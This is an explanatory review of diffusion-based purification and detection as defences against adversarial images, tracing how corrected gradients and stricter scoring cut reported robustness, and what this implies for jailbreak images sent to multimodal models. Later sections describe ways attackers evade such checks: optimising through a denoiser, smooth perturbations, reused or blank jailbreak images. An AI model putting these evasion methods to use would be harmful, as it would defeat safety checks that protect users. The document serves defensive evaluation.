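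A service could clean only the flagged images, as CIDER-de does, so that other images lose no detail, but attack images that the detector misses would then reach the model uncleaned.

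## How much robustness did diffusion purification keep under careful attack?

Researchers have attacked DiffPure much harder on image classifiers, its original use, than on multimodal models. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, DiffPure's robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly) was initially about 71%. Later groups improved the attack, kept the same purifier and perturbation budget, and measured 45% to 51%. Under a stricter scoring rule, the figure was 17%.

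### The original claims

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on classifiers, on 512 random test images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.64% with the classifier WideResNet-28-10 and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. An undefended classifier scores close to zero under such attacks. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Its best result on the smaller network without extra data was 65.24%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure scored between 40.93% and 44.39% with three classifiers, 3 to 8 points above adversarial training.

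The usual explanation for these results is that denoising projects an attacked image back onto the set of natural images, without the adversarial pattern. Kassis and colleagues restate a formula from earlier work that expresses this for an ideal denoiser. If x is the incoming image and z is a possible output,

P(z | x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−α‖z − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

Here p(z) is the density of natural images at z, and α is the factor from DiffPure's noising formula. The first term favours natural outputs, and the second favours outputs close to the incoming image.

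The second term can be large. If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the second term at t* = 0.1 favours the attacked image over the clean one by a factor of more than 10^22. The denoiser will favour the clean image only if its density under the natural-image distribution is higher by an even larger factor. Densities in thousands of dimensions can differ by that much, so the argument may still hold, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. A natural output can also have the wrong label. If a plausible picture of a cat lies close to an attacked picture of a dog, even an ideal denoiser may return the cat.

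### Why the early attacks were weak

A white-box attacker who takes DiffPure into account must compute a gradient through the whole denoising pass, which may run a large neural network a hundred times. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, name three obstacles: gradients can shrink to nothing or blow up over thousands of layers, the calculation needs a lot of memory, and the random noise makes every result different.

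The memory problem arises because ordinary software keeps every intermediate result until it has computed the gradient. Researchers have got around it in four ways:

- **Ignoring the purifier.** The attacker computes gradients as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged, as in the adaptive test of DiffCAP.
- **The adjoint method.** The program solves a second equation that runs backwards from the purified image, so it doesn't need to store the steps in between. Nie and colleagues used this method. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the result drift away from the true gradient.
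- **A shorter run.** The attacker computes gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps.
- **Recomputation.** The program stores only the intermediate images, then repeats one denoising step at a time to recover the details it needs. This gives exact gradients if the repeated steps match the original ones.

Kassis and colleagues found that the condition for recomputation is often not met. They suspect that rounding caused several earlier programs to repeat the steps at slightly different noise levels. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this mistake produced an error as large as the gradient after a hundred steps. They also found that the code of *DiffHammer* (2024), an attack by Kaibo Wang and colleagues, paired intermediate images from a run that used small steps with gradients meant for a run that used larger ones.

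Purification is also random, so the gradient from a single run reflects that run's noise as well as the changes to the image that would work on average. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. With too few runs, the attack keeps changing direction, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Better gradients with the same scoring

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure on WideResNet-28-10 with two kinds of gradient. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients from a shorter denoising run. The adjoint method is exact in theory and the shorter run is only an approximation, so the adjoint method must have performed badly in practice. Robust accuracy also depended on the attack. With gradients from the shorter run, it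 was 63.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under a simpler attack that averaged over the purifier's randomness.

These results reversed the CIFAR-10 comparison with adversarial training. Under the simpler attack, three adversarially trained versions of the same network scored between 65% and 66%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure and the best adversarially trained network scored almost the same, at 38.71% and 39.11%.

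Kang and colleagues used recomputation and also had the attack disrupt the image at intermediate denoising steps. They measured robust accuracies of 46.88% on the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, 45.31% on the larger one and 28.13% to 32.81% on ImageNet. All nine of their robust accuracies for DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they may have used as few as 64 images. With 64 images, a result of 47% has a margin of error of about 12 points. They give the ImageNet noise level as 0.015, a tenth of the level Nie and colleagues used. This is probably a misprint, because the clean accuracies are identical to the original ones.

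Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) give a more precise evaluation in *ADBM*. They ran an attack with recomputed gradients three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images and measured 45.83% robustness. Doubling the number of random runs per step gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, so more computation no longer made this attack stronger. They compare the result with earlier scores for WideResNet-70-16, which is presumably the classifier they used.

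Kassis and colleagues first changed only the gradients and kept the usual scoring. DiffPure's robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 fell to 48.05%. They compare this with 62.11%, which Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 using gradients that were also meant to be exact. Gradient errors may have inflated that earlier result by about 14 points. Lee and Kim had already brought accuracy down to 46.84% in 2023, and the difference between their result and 48.05% is too small to distinguish with a sample of 256 images.

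When Nie and colleagues removed the random noise from the denoising half of DiffPure, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence harder to attack. Li and colleagues later compared random and deterministic denoising under their stronger attack, and robust accuracy was 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% with deterministic denoising. The advantage of randomness had shrunk from 31 points to fewer than 5. Most of the original advantage probably came from the difficulty of computing gradients through a random process, since the deterministic version scored about 40% in both tests.

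DiffPure kept most of its accuracy against attackers who couldn't compute gradients. In tests by Kang and colleagues, two attacks that only query the classifier lowered accuracy from about 90% on clean images to about 83%.

### One purification or many?

The figures above come from purifying each finished attack image once and checking the label. But purification is random, so the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image in 20% of purifications. A single check has an 80% chance of counting that image as robust. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that the classifier gets it right every time is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

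*DiffHammer* introduced a stricter measure, worst-case robustness, which counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels every one of several purified copies correctly. *DiffHammer* motivates this measure with the example of a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam or phishing filter often can't limit attempts.

They also propose a majority vote, in which the defender purifies the image several times, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. In the example above, six or more of ten copies would have the wrong label less than 1% of the time. An attacker then needs an image that is misclassified on most runs.

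The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy under the different rules. All CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 8/255, and all ImageNet results use 4/255. WRN stands for WideResNet, and DeiT-S is a transformer classifier.

| Evaluation | Scoring rule | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | ImageNet, DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification | 70.64% | 71.29% | 44.39% | 43.18% |
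| Lee and Kim | One purification | 46.84% | 51.13% | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | One purification | 46.88% | 45.31% | 31.25% | 32.81% |
| Li and colleagues | One purification | – | 45.83% | – | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.05% | – | – | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | All 20 copies of the final image correct | 30.86% | 35.16% | – | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Worst case of 10 copies (8 on ImageNet) | – | 17.19% | 12.11% | 21.09% |
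| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of 10 copies (8 on ImageNet) | – | 39.45% | 29.69% | 32.81% |

Kassis and colleagues used 256 random images per dataset and report no error bars for these results. Sampling error alone is about 6 points either way for the 39.45% and 5 points for the 17.19%. The sample is small because the attack is slow. On a data-centre graphics card, one attack step on a single ImageNet photograph took about 75 seconds with eight purified copies.

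To measure worst-case accuracy, Kassis and colleagues check the purified copies after every attack step and stop at the first error, so one image can be purified as many as a thousand times. If the classifier had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error each time, the attack would succeed on 63% of images purified that many times. Some unattacked images would also fail this test, but they measured clean accuracy with only one purification, so the fall from 89.06% clean accuracy to 17.19% worst-case accuracy isn't a like-for-like comparison.

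However, luck doesn't seem to explain most of the fall. Checking 128 copies at each step instead of ten gave a worst-case robustness of 17.58%, one image more than before. If many of the surviving images had a small chance of failing, the extra checks should have caught some of them. The majority vote is also much less sensitive to rare errors, and on the larger CIFAR-10 classifier the attack still defeated it on about 60% of images, including the few the classifier mislabels without an attack.

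Voting over 128 copies raised robust accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 classifier to 47.7%, but purification took about 27 seconds instead of 7. Even with voting, attacks that used more accurate gradients were stronger. With ten copies, robust accuracy was 72.27% when the attacker ignored the purifier in the gradient calculation, 43.75% when the attacker calculated gradients through a shorter denoising run, and 39.45% when the attacker used exact gradients. Testing only the first attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by 33 points.

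### Improvements that disappeared under stronger attacks

A harmful change to a purifier can also look harmless under weak attacks. GDMP, a purifier that Jinyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, guides each denoising step towards the input image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of guidance and with none.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, gradients ignore the purifier | Robust accuracy, better gradients |
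|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under the weak attack, guidance seemed to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, but under the stronger one it removed most of the protection. This is probably because guiding the output towards the incoming image also guides it towards the adversarial pattern.

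Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's test, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness. The classifier scored 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. It already resisted the attack, so the purifier's damage to the image may have outweighed its benefit. With an ordinary classifier, increasing the noise from t* = 0.1 to t* = 0.2 raised robust accuracy from 44.77% to 50.43% but lowered clean accuracy.

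The largest correction was to the robust accuracy reported for *MimicDiffusion* (2024), a purifier by Kaiyu Song and colleagues. It starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the denoising, so no part of the attacked image passes directly into the output. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on WideResNet-28-10, which is higher than DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images. This should have raised doubts about the strength of the attack.

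Kassis and colleagues traced the result to a missing gradient. The incoming image can affect the output only through the guidance, which is a gradient. An attacker therefore has to take the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't do unless the programmer asks for it. Without that second gradient, the attack had no useful information about how to change the image.

With the missing part restored, worst-case robustness over 128 copies was 2.73% on WideResNet-28-10 and 4.30% on WideResNet-70-16. The drop from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects both the better attack and the stricter scoring. Under a majority vote, robustness was 25.78% and 27.73%, well below DiffPure's 47.7% on the larger classifier with the same number of copies.

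### Smooth changes instead of speckle

The attacks described so far limit the change to each colour value separately and tend to produce fine speckle. A majority vote partly protects against them because different random noise hides different parts of the speckle. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried low-frequency perturbations, which are smooth, shading-like changes that noise hides less well. They adapted the idea from an attack that removes watermarks from images.

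This attack limits the perceptual distance between the original and altered images, not the change to each pixel. LPIPS measures this distance by comparing a neural network's responses to the two images. The limit was 0.05, a value from earlier work that Kassis and colleagues treat as a guarantee that people won't notice the change. They include example images but no study with human viewers, so "guarantee" is too strong.

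Even under a majority vote, the attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 0% on all three ImageNet classifiers. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16, or seven and eight images out of 256. GDMP scored between 0% and 0.39%. DiffPure scored 0.78% with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, so adversarial training didn't help either.

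For WideResNet-70-16, the comparable result with a pixel budget is 47.7%, because both tests used 128 copies. The difference of about 45 points can't all be credited to smoothness, because an attacker without a limit per pixel can also make larger changes. Separating the two effects would require a test of smooth perturbations within 8/255. The result still shows that a purifier can keep nearly half of its accuracy under one limit and almost none under another that also keeps the images similar to the originals.

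Kassis and colleagues also tried StAdv, an older attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing their colours. It defeated every purified classifier they tested under a majority vote, but it visibly damaged the ImageNet photographs, so they excluded it from their main results. That makes sense if the attacker has to avoid notice, but someone who uploads a jailbreak image doesn't have to.

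### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that an attack through the purifier mainly targets the purifier's diffusion model, not the classifier, and makes it generate images that the classifier gets wrong.

Their proof starts with Q(x), the probability that the classifier mislabels a purified copy of x. Denoising can follow many random paths from x to a finished image, so Q(x) is a sum over all of them:

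Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | end of path) · p(path | x) d(path)

The first term depends only on the finished image, and the incoming image x appears only in the second. The gradient is therefore

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | end of path) · ∇p(path | x) d(path)

In this form, the attacker can only change how likely the diffusion model is to produce each finished image, not how the classifier labels it. The proof then shows that averaging ordinary gradients over enough purifications estimates the same gradient, so a standard attack follows it without any special design.

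The result is correct if the functions are smooth enough, but it proves less than the theorem's wording suggests. The theorem describes the attack as modifying the diffusion model's parameters, although the trained weights never change. The notation only means that the same network behaves differently on different inputs. The theorem also gives no lower bound on how often an attack succeeds. The gradient could be tiny, or following it could fail to produce a successful attack within the perturbation budget.

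The proof also doesn't show that the diffusion model is the weak part. The attack program calculates the same gradient by the chain rule, and the classifier's own gradient then appears in every term. The proof uses almost nothing specific to diffusion models. The same equations would hold if the purifier only added Gaussian noise and did no denoising, even though there would be no trained network to steer. They would also hold for an ideal denoiser that obeyed the projection formula exactly.

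The measured accuracies, the gradient errors and the argument against scoring on a single purification don't depend on the theorem. A reader can therefore reject the theoretical explanation and still accept that DiffPure's original figures were much too high.

The claim that attacks designed for purifiers are unnecessary once the gradients are accurate does rest on the theorem, but the evidence for it is mixed. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack was no better than the standard attack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote. On ImageNet with DeiT-S it was worse, leaving 42.21% of images correctly labelled, compared with 32.81% for the standard attack. DiffHammer also did worse than the standard attack against GDMP under a majority vote, but against DiffPure it reduced worst-case robustness to 10.16%, compared with the standard attack's 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues treat such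 differences as random variation, but the DiffPure gap is 18 images out of 256, which is more than chance would usually produce. The theorem doesn't prove the claim, because an attack can follow the correct gradient and still not be the most efficient way to search.

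## Have newer purifiers or mathematical guarantees restored the protection?

Newer purifiers score higher than DiffPure in their designers' own tests, but the tests differ too much for a fair ranking. Mathematical guarantees cover every change to an image up to a certain size, but that size is much smaller than the changes a jailbreak attacker can make. Both sets of results below come from image classifiers, not multimodal models.

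### Training the denoiser on attacked images

Li and colleagues, whose attack cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 46%, also proposed a fix called ADBM (Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model). DiffPure relies on noise to make attacked and clean images look alike. ADBM trains the diffusion model further on noised attacked images so that it learns to recover the clean originals. CoDefend also learns from pairs of attacked and clean images, but ADBM changes the denoising path itself.

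At denoising step t, the training image is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε + c_t · δ

where x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and δ is the adversarial perturbation. The weight c_t shrinks during denoising. If denoising starts at step 100, c_t is about 0.95 there, 0.26 at step 50 and 0 at the end. The network learns to estimate the Gaussian noise plus a share of the perturbation, so each step should remove some of both. Li and colleagues chose c_t so that δ drops out of the formula for a denoising step, because a defender never knows the perturbation.

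The training attacks were generated through the denoiser and a frozen classifier, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The extra training took 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the original training.

Li and colleagues then attacked ADBM with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random purifications per step. They report ordinary accuracy rather than worst-case or majority-vote accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with both purifiers using five deterministic denoising steps, ADBM scored 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%. DiffPure's original version, with 100 random steps, had scored 45.83% under the same kind of attack. ADBM's lead of about two points over that version is within the reported variation of 2.2 points.

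ADBM has a clearer advantage over adversarial training against kinds of attack not seen in training. The best adversarially trained classifier scored 70.7% against the kind of attack it had trained on, but 8.5% and 29.0% against attacks that limited the sum of the changes or their overall length. ADBM scored 49.6% and 63.3% against those two attacks, although it had trained on neither. DiffPure scored nearly as high, at 44.3% and 60.8%.

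Li and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between ADBM's output and the clean image falls to zero if the training loss does. This doesn't guarantee protection, because attackers search for images on which the trained network still makes large errors.

### Adding much more noise

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, tried to hide the attack under far stronger noise. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, their best CIFAR-10 setting adds noise with a standard deviation of 16. The equivalent for DiffPure at t* = 0.1 is about 0.34. A denoiser starting from so much noise would normally invent a new picture, so NADD keeps mixing the input back in:

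new image = (1 − w) · denoised image + w · (input + random offset)

The weight w shrinks as the noise falls and reaches zero once the noise is below a chosen level, 0.585 in the main setting. The diffusion model then completes the remaining steps alone. The offset has a random direction and a length between two limits. It is meant to keep the result close enough to the input to preserve the subject, but far enough from it that the attack does not return.

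The input contains the attack, and when Nguyen and colleagues kept mixing the input in until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. The final steps without mixing therefore seem essential, and they start from noise only about 1.7 times as strong as DiffPure's. More initial noise did help, but the figure of 16 overstates how thoroughly NADD hides the input.

The offset is also small. The maximum length that worked best was between 0.4 and 1.0, whereas a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of at least 1.7. After such a change, NADD pulls the image towards a point that is closer to the attacked image than to the clean one.

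A theorem in the paper guarantees a high probability that the result stays within the outer limit. For the inner limit, which is supposed to keep the attack from returning, the guaranteed probability is only 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. With 38 steps, that is about 0.5%. Neither bound guarantees a correct label, so the evidence that NADD works comes from its tests.

Nguyen and colleagues ran those tests themselves. NADD's denoising run is short enough that they could compute full gradients. They attacked 512 images, using 200 steps with 20 random samples per step, and purified each finished image once. NADD kept 59.52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for an improved purifier by Lee and Kim that cleans each image eight times. Both comparison figures come from Lee and Kim's paper, where the attack used approximate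 gradients, so NADD's lead doesn't come from facing weaker gradients. The improvement looks real, though two in five attacks still succeeded.

On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.23% at 4/255, two points above Lee and Kim's purifier. This result is less reliable because the attack was AutoAttack, which had left NADD with 71.09% on CIFAR-10, nearly 12 points more than the simpler attack did. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction step for future work. NADD was much faster, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture compared with 47 seconds for the purifier with eight passes.

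### Optimising the image at test time

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, replace the single denoising run with a search. TARO starts from the incoming image and repeats four operations, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 settings:

1. It makes two noisy copies of the current image, one with less noise and one with more.
2. The diffusion model estimates a clean image from each copy in a single jump.
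3. The program combines the lightly noised estimate u_f and the heavily noised estimate u_c into a target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
4. It moves the current image a little towards that target.

The heavily noised estimate, u_c, should contain less of the attack but also less detail than the lightly noised estimate, u_f. With the usual setting of γ = 1.4, the target equals 1.4u_f − 0.4u_c. If u_f is 0.60 and u_c is 0.50 for a pixel, the target is 0.64. TARO therefore exaggerates whatever is present only in the lightly noised estimate, which could include traces of the attack as well as real detail. Robust accuracy was 87.0% at γ = 1.5 and 55.8% at γ = 3, which is consistent with TARO amplifying those traces.

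A variant called TARO-2-AA adds a second network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. It is the only TARO variant tested against the smooth, low-frequency perturbations that Kassis and colleagues introduced. It scored 90.10%, while DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both scored 0.0%. Wesego and Rooshenas ran this test three times on 64 images, with 100 attack steps and 20 random samples per step.

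The 90.10% score may not hold up against later attacks. The description of the test doesn't explain how the attack computed gradients through TARO's repeated updates. The score is also only 2.5 points below the variant's accuracy on unattacked images in the main test, and *MimicDiffusion* had a similarly small gap before a corrected attack removed nearly all its robustness. TARO-2-AA scored 94.7% on images made to attack DiffPure, so attacking it directly was only slightly more effective than reusing another purifier's attack images, which means either the defence is very strong or the direct attack used poor information about it.

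The missing result for plain TARO matters because plain TARO did worse, scoring 69.2%, when the attack limited the overall length of the change. Low-frequency perturbations are smoother and more widely spread, and Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that such distortions are harder for TARO to correct.

The main test approximates the gradient through all of TARO's updates with a single step, which is a known weakness. Plain TARO-2 scored 88.27% on that test. With AutoAttack and gradients through the full process, it scored 71.09% on 128 images, slightly below an older optimisation method at 74.22%, while TARO-2-AA scored 87.50%. AutoAttack was the weaker of two attacks on both DiffPure and NADD, so a more informative test would combine full gradients with the other, simpler attack, many steps and many random samples. Wesego and Rooshenas don't report that combination.

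The table shows how far the CIFAR-10 tests differ. The purifiers' designers ran all of them.

| Purifier | Attack and gradients | Random samples per step | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | 200 steps, exact | 20 | Ordinary accuracy | 47.7% |
| NADD | 200 steps, exact | 20 | One purification | 59.5% |
| TARO-2 | 20 steps, approximate | 20 | 20 purifications per image | 88.3% |
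| TARO-2 | AutoAttack, full process | Not stated | Not stated | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | Low-frequency, 100 steps, gradients not stated | 20 | Not stated | 90.1% |

Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested CLIPure, another purifier that optimises the image, and found that a gradient error had made its original results misleading. The reported scores for its two versions, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0.0% when the attack took the gradient of the purifier's own gradient. The original test of *MimicDiffusion* had also omitted this step.

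### Why one common test flatters diffusion purifiers

Let g be the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and let J be the matrix that describes how each purified pixel responds to each input pixel. The attacker's exact gradient is Jᵀg. BPDA, a shortcut that ignores the purifier in this calculation, replaces J with the identity matrix.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why the shortcut's success depends on the purifier. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image little, so a useful change to the output is usually a useful change to the input too. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to a clean image, and the shortcut then gives the attacker a poor direction. They support this explanation with maps of how purifiers alter a clean image. Comparing the purifier's Jacobian J directly with the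 identity matrix would give stronger evidence, because an output can resemble the input and still respond differently to small changes.

Attack results fit the explanation. At 4/255, the shortcut fooled the classifier on 77.6% of images behind a mean filter and 81.8% behind a filter that adds noise and blurs, but 15.8% behind DiffPure. An attack using gradients through a fast diffusion purifier raised the DiffPure figure to 63.6%. Both DiffPure figures measure transfer, because the attacker optimised the images with the fast purifier and never used DiffPure. Exact gradients were also stronger than the shortcut in tests that attacked the purifier directly. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under the shortcut and 45.83% under exact gradients, while NADD kept 85.24% and 59.52%.

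Surviving this shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. Results under the shortcut don't reliably rank purifiers either. Wesego and Rooshenas list ADBM at 70.51% under the shortcut, below DiffPure's 81.40%, although ADBM did better than DiffPure under exact gradients.

The transfer results also weaken the case for keeping a purifier secret. The attack optimised through the fast purifier succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across eight target purifiers it had no access to. Every purifier fed the same classifier, which helped the attacker. The study did not attack ADBM, NADD or TARO.

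### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack

A different approach proves that no sufficiently small change can alter a classifier's decision. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them and returns the commonest label. If that label would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

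R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99.

The reason is geometric. A change of length L shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by L/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the copies with other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The original label then keeps a share of

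Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

which stays above one half as long as L is less than R. This argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so a cleverer attack can't break it.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p low and the radius small or zero. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues solved this by denoising each noisy copy with an existing diffusion model before classifying it. The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the denoiser is poor, although p would then be lower. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5.

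That length is small for a photograph. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99:

- certified radius: 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16
- colour values in a 224 by 224 image: 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528
- length of a change of 8/255 to every value: √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

The attack's change to the image is more than ten times as long as the guarantee allows. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 1.16 would alter each value by about 0.76/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If every value changes by 64/255, a budget that Qi and colleagues used for jailbreak images, the length is about 97.

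More noise can't close the gap, because covering 8/255 with p still at 0.99 would require a σ of about 5.2, five times the whole pixel range, and the picture would be lost. A higher p doesn't help enough either, because the defender has to estimate it from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the defender could establish a radius of only about 1.9 at σ = 0.5, with 99.9% confidence. Li and colleagues consider the amount of sampling required a serious obstacle to practical use.

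The guarantee also applies only to the result of the vote, so it doesn't cover DiffPure or ADBM when they purify an image once. Wesego and Rooshenas state that TARO has no certificate.

### From labels to answers

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it can give noisy copies of an image the same label, but a multimodal model can phrase the same refusal in hundreds of ways. If no exact wording makes up more than half of the model's answers to the copies, the formula gives no certified radius, even when all the answers mean the same thing.

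A developer could restore a fixed list of labels by having a judge program mark each answer "harmful" or "harmless". Suppose a harmful request paired with an ordinary photograph gets a harmless answer on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The formula then guarantees that the same request gets mostly harmless answers when paired with any image within a distance of 1.16 from that photograph. Individual answers could still be harmful. At a distance of 0.5, the formula guarantees only that about 91% of answers are harmless, so a user who received one random answer per attempt could keep trying until a harmful one appeared. The service would have to take the majority vote before answering.

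Such a vote would be slow. Establishing p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes about 690 copies, and the answers to all of them must be harmless. Xu and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds per answer from LLaVA-v1.5, so generating the answers one after another would take over an hour. The certificate would also depend on the judge's accuracy and apply to only one wording of the request. If the model answers a harmful request whatever the image shows, smoothing would certify "harmful" as the stable majority.

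A detector already has two fixed labels, "attack" and "harmless", so the formula applies to it directly. But the guarantee can work against the defender, because a detector certified to pass an ordinary photograph will also pass every attack image within the radius around it. Certifying the "attack" verdict around a known jailbreak image would be more useful, since it would stop an attacker from evading the detector with tiny edits to that file, though not from optimising a new image outside the radius.

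## What can a diffusion-based check protect a multimodal model against?

The best-supported use of a diffusion-based check is against people who reuse published jailbreak images. Strong denoising has also worked fairly well against attackers who have the model's weights but don't know about the defence, though that test involved purifiers and included no harmful requests. There is little evidence about attackers who do know about the defence. The check has little to detect in images that carry the harm in readable text or a depicted scene.

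### From classifiers to multimodal models

DiffPure's corrected score of about 46% on CIFAR-10 can't serve as an estimate for jailbreak images, where higher resolution and larger allowed changes both favour the attacker. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and noise hides a pattern less well when the pattern covers more values. The main classifier tests also capped the change to each colour value at 4/255 or 8/255, while someone uploading a jailbreak image can change values by 64/255 or more.

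The attacker's goal probably favours the defender, because a jailbreak has to make the model write a whole harmful answer, while an attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label. This advantage varies between models, since some write harmful answers with no perturbation. Robust accuracy and detection rate also measure different things, and no formula converts one into the other. Because some of these differences favour the defender and others favour the attacker, the classifier figures don't show whether a detector would do better or worse than 46%.

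The lesson about testing carries over better to multimodal models. On classifiers, correcting the attack's gradients alone sharply reduced DiffPure's measured robustness. The same gradient error can occur when testing a multimodal model, because an attacker who optimises through a denoiser must calculate how its output responds to each input pixel. That part of the calculation is the same whether a classifier or an image encoder comes next.

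CIDER may be easier to attack with accurate gradients than DiffPure. Its running time suggests that it estimates each of its seven denoised images in a single step. If so, the gradient passes through one network evaluation per image instead of a hundred in a row.

The classifier results show that a high detection rate on ready-made images is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch an attacker who optimises through it. They don't prove that a strong attack on CIDER exists. Poor gradients inflated several purifiers' scores, but some protection usually remained once researchers corrected the gradients.

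### What a detector requires of the attacker

A purifier and a detector set the attacker different conditions:

- **Purifier:** the model must comply when it receives the cleaned image.
- **Detector:** the model must comply when it receives the original image, and the similarity shift must not exceed τ.

Xu and colleagues' CIDER passes the original image to the model whenever its check raises no alarm, so an attack doesn't have to survive denoising to succeed. Even if denoising erased the whole pattern, the attack would still work if this barely changed the image's similarity to the text. Evidence that purification removes an attack therefore doesn't show that a detector would catch it.

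CIDER also places few constraints on the attacker. It compares seven shifts with τ, so for small changes it restricts the image in at most seven of the roughly 150,000 directions in which a 224 by 224 picture can vary. An optimiser can use the other directions, provided that changes along some of them still make the model comply.

That proviso is the defender's best argument. If Xu and colleagues are right that a jailbreak image works by carrying the harmful content of the request, an attacker who reduces the shift will also weaken the jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their adaptive test, but the search was short and the target was a classifier.

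Nobody has measured how severe the conflict is for jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues' images make models comply with requests that weren't used in the optimisation, which suggests that an image doesn't have to match the request closely. An attacker could also look for a pattern that survives denoising, as smooth perturbations did in attacks on classifiers. The shift would then be small because denoising had changed little.

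Adding a detector can't make an attack easier, since any image that passes the check and succeeds would also have worked on the undefended model. How much harder it makes the attack has to be measured.

### Reused attack images

The easiest attacker to stop is one who downloads a published jailbreak image and pairs it with a request. Most tests of CIDER use this kind of attack. CIDER caught most such pairs in its designers' test but did worse than chance on two of three models in the test by Liang and colleagues, so the protection depends on calibrating the check with the kind of traffic the service receives.

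Blocking these files may also hinder attackers less than it seems. Weng and colleagues compared five optimised attacks with a blank image on six older multimodal models. According to one of their two judges, the models answered an average of 29.2% of harmful requests when sent as text alone and 44.5% when sent with a blank image. The averages for the five optimised attacks ranged from 39.5% to 46.1%. The perturbation does matter on some of these models, but on average an attacker without the published files could do about as well with a blank image, which CIDER would probably let through.

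### Images made without knowledge of the defence

A more capable attacker computes a new image but doesn't know that a diffusion model will examine it. In much of the research, the attacker has even less access. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 36 give the attacker no access to the target model's internals, and 16 give full access. An attacker without this access has to query the service or transfer an image from an open model.

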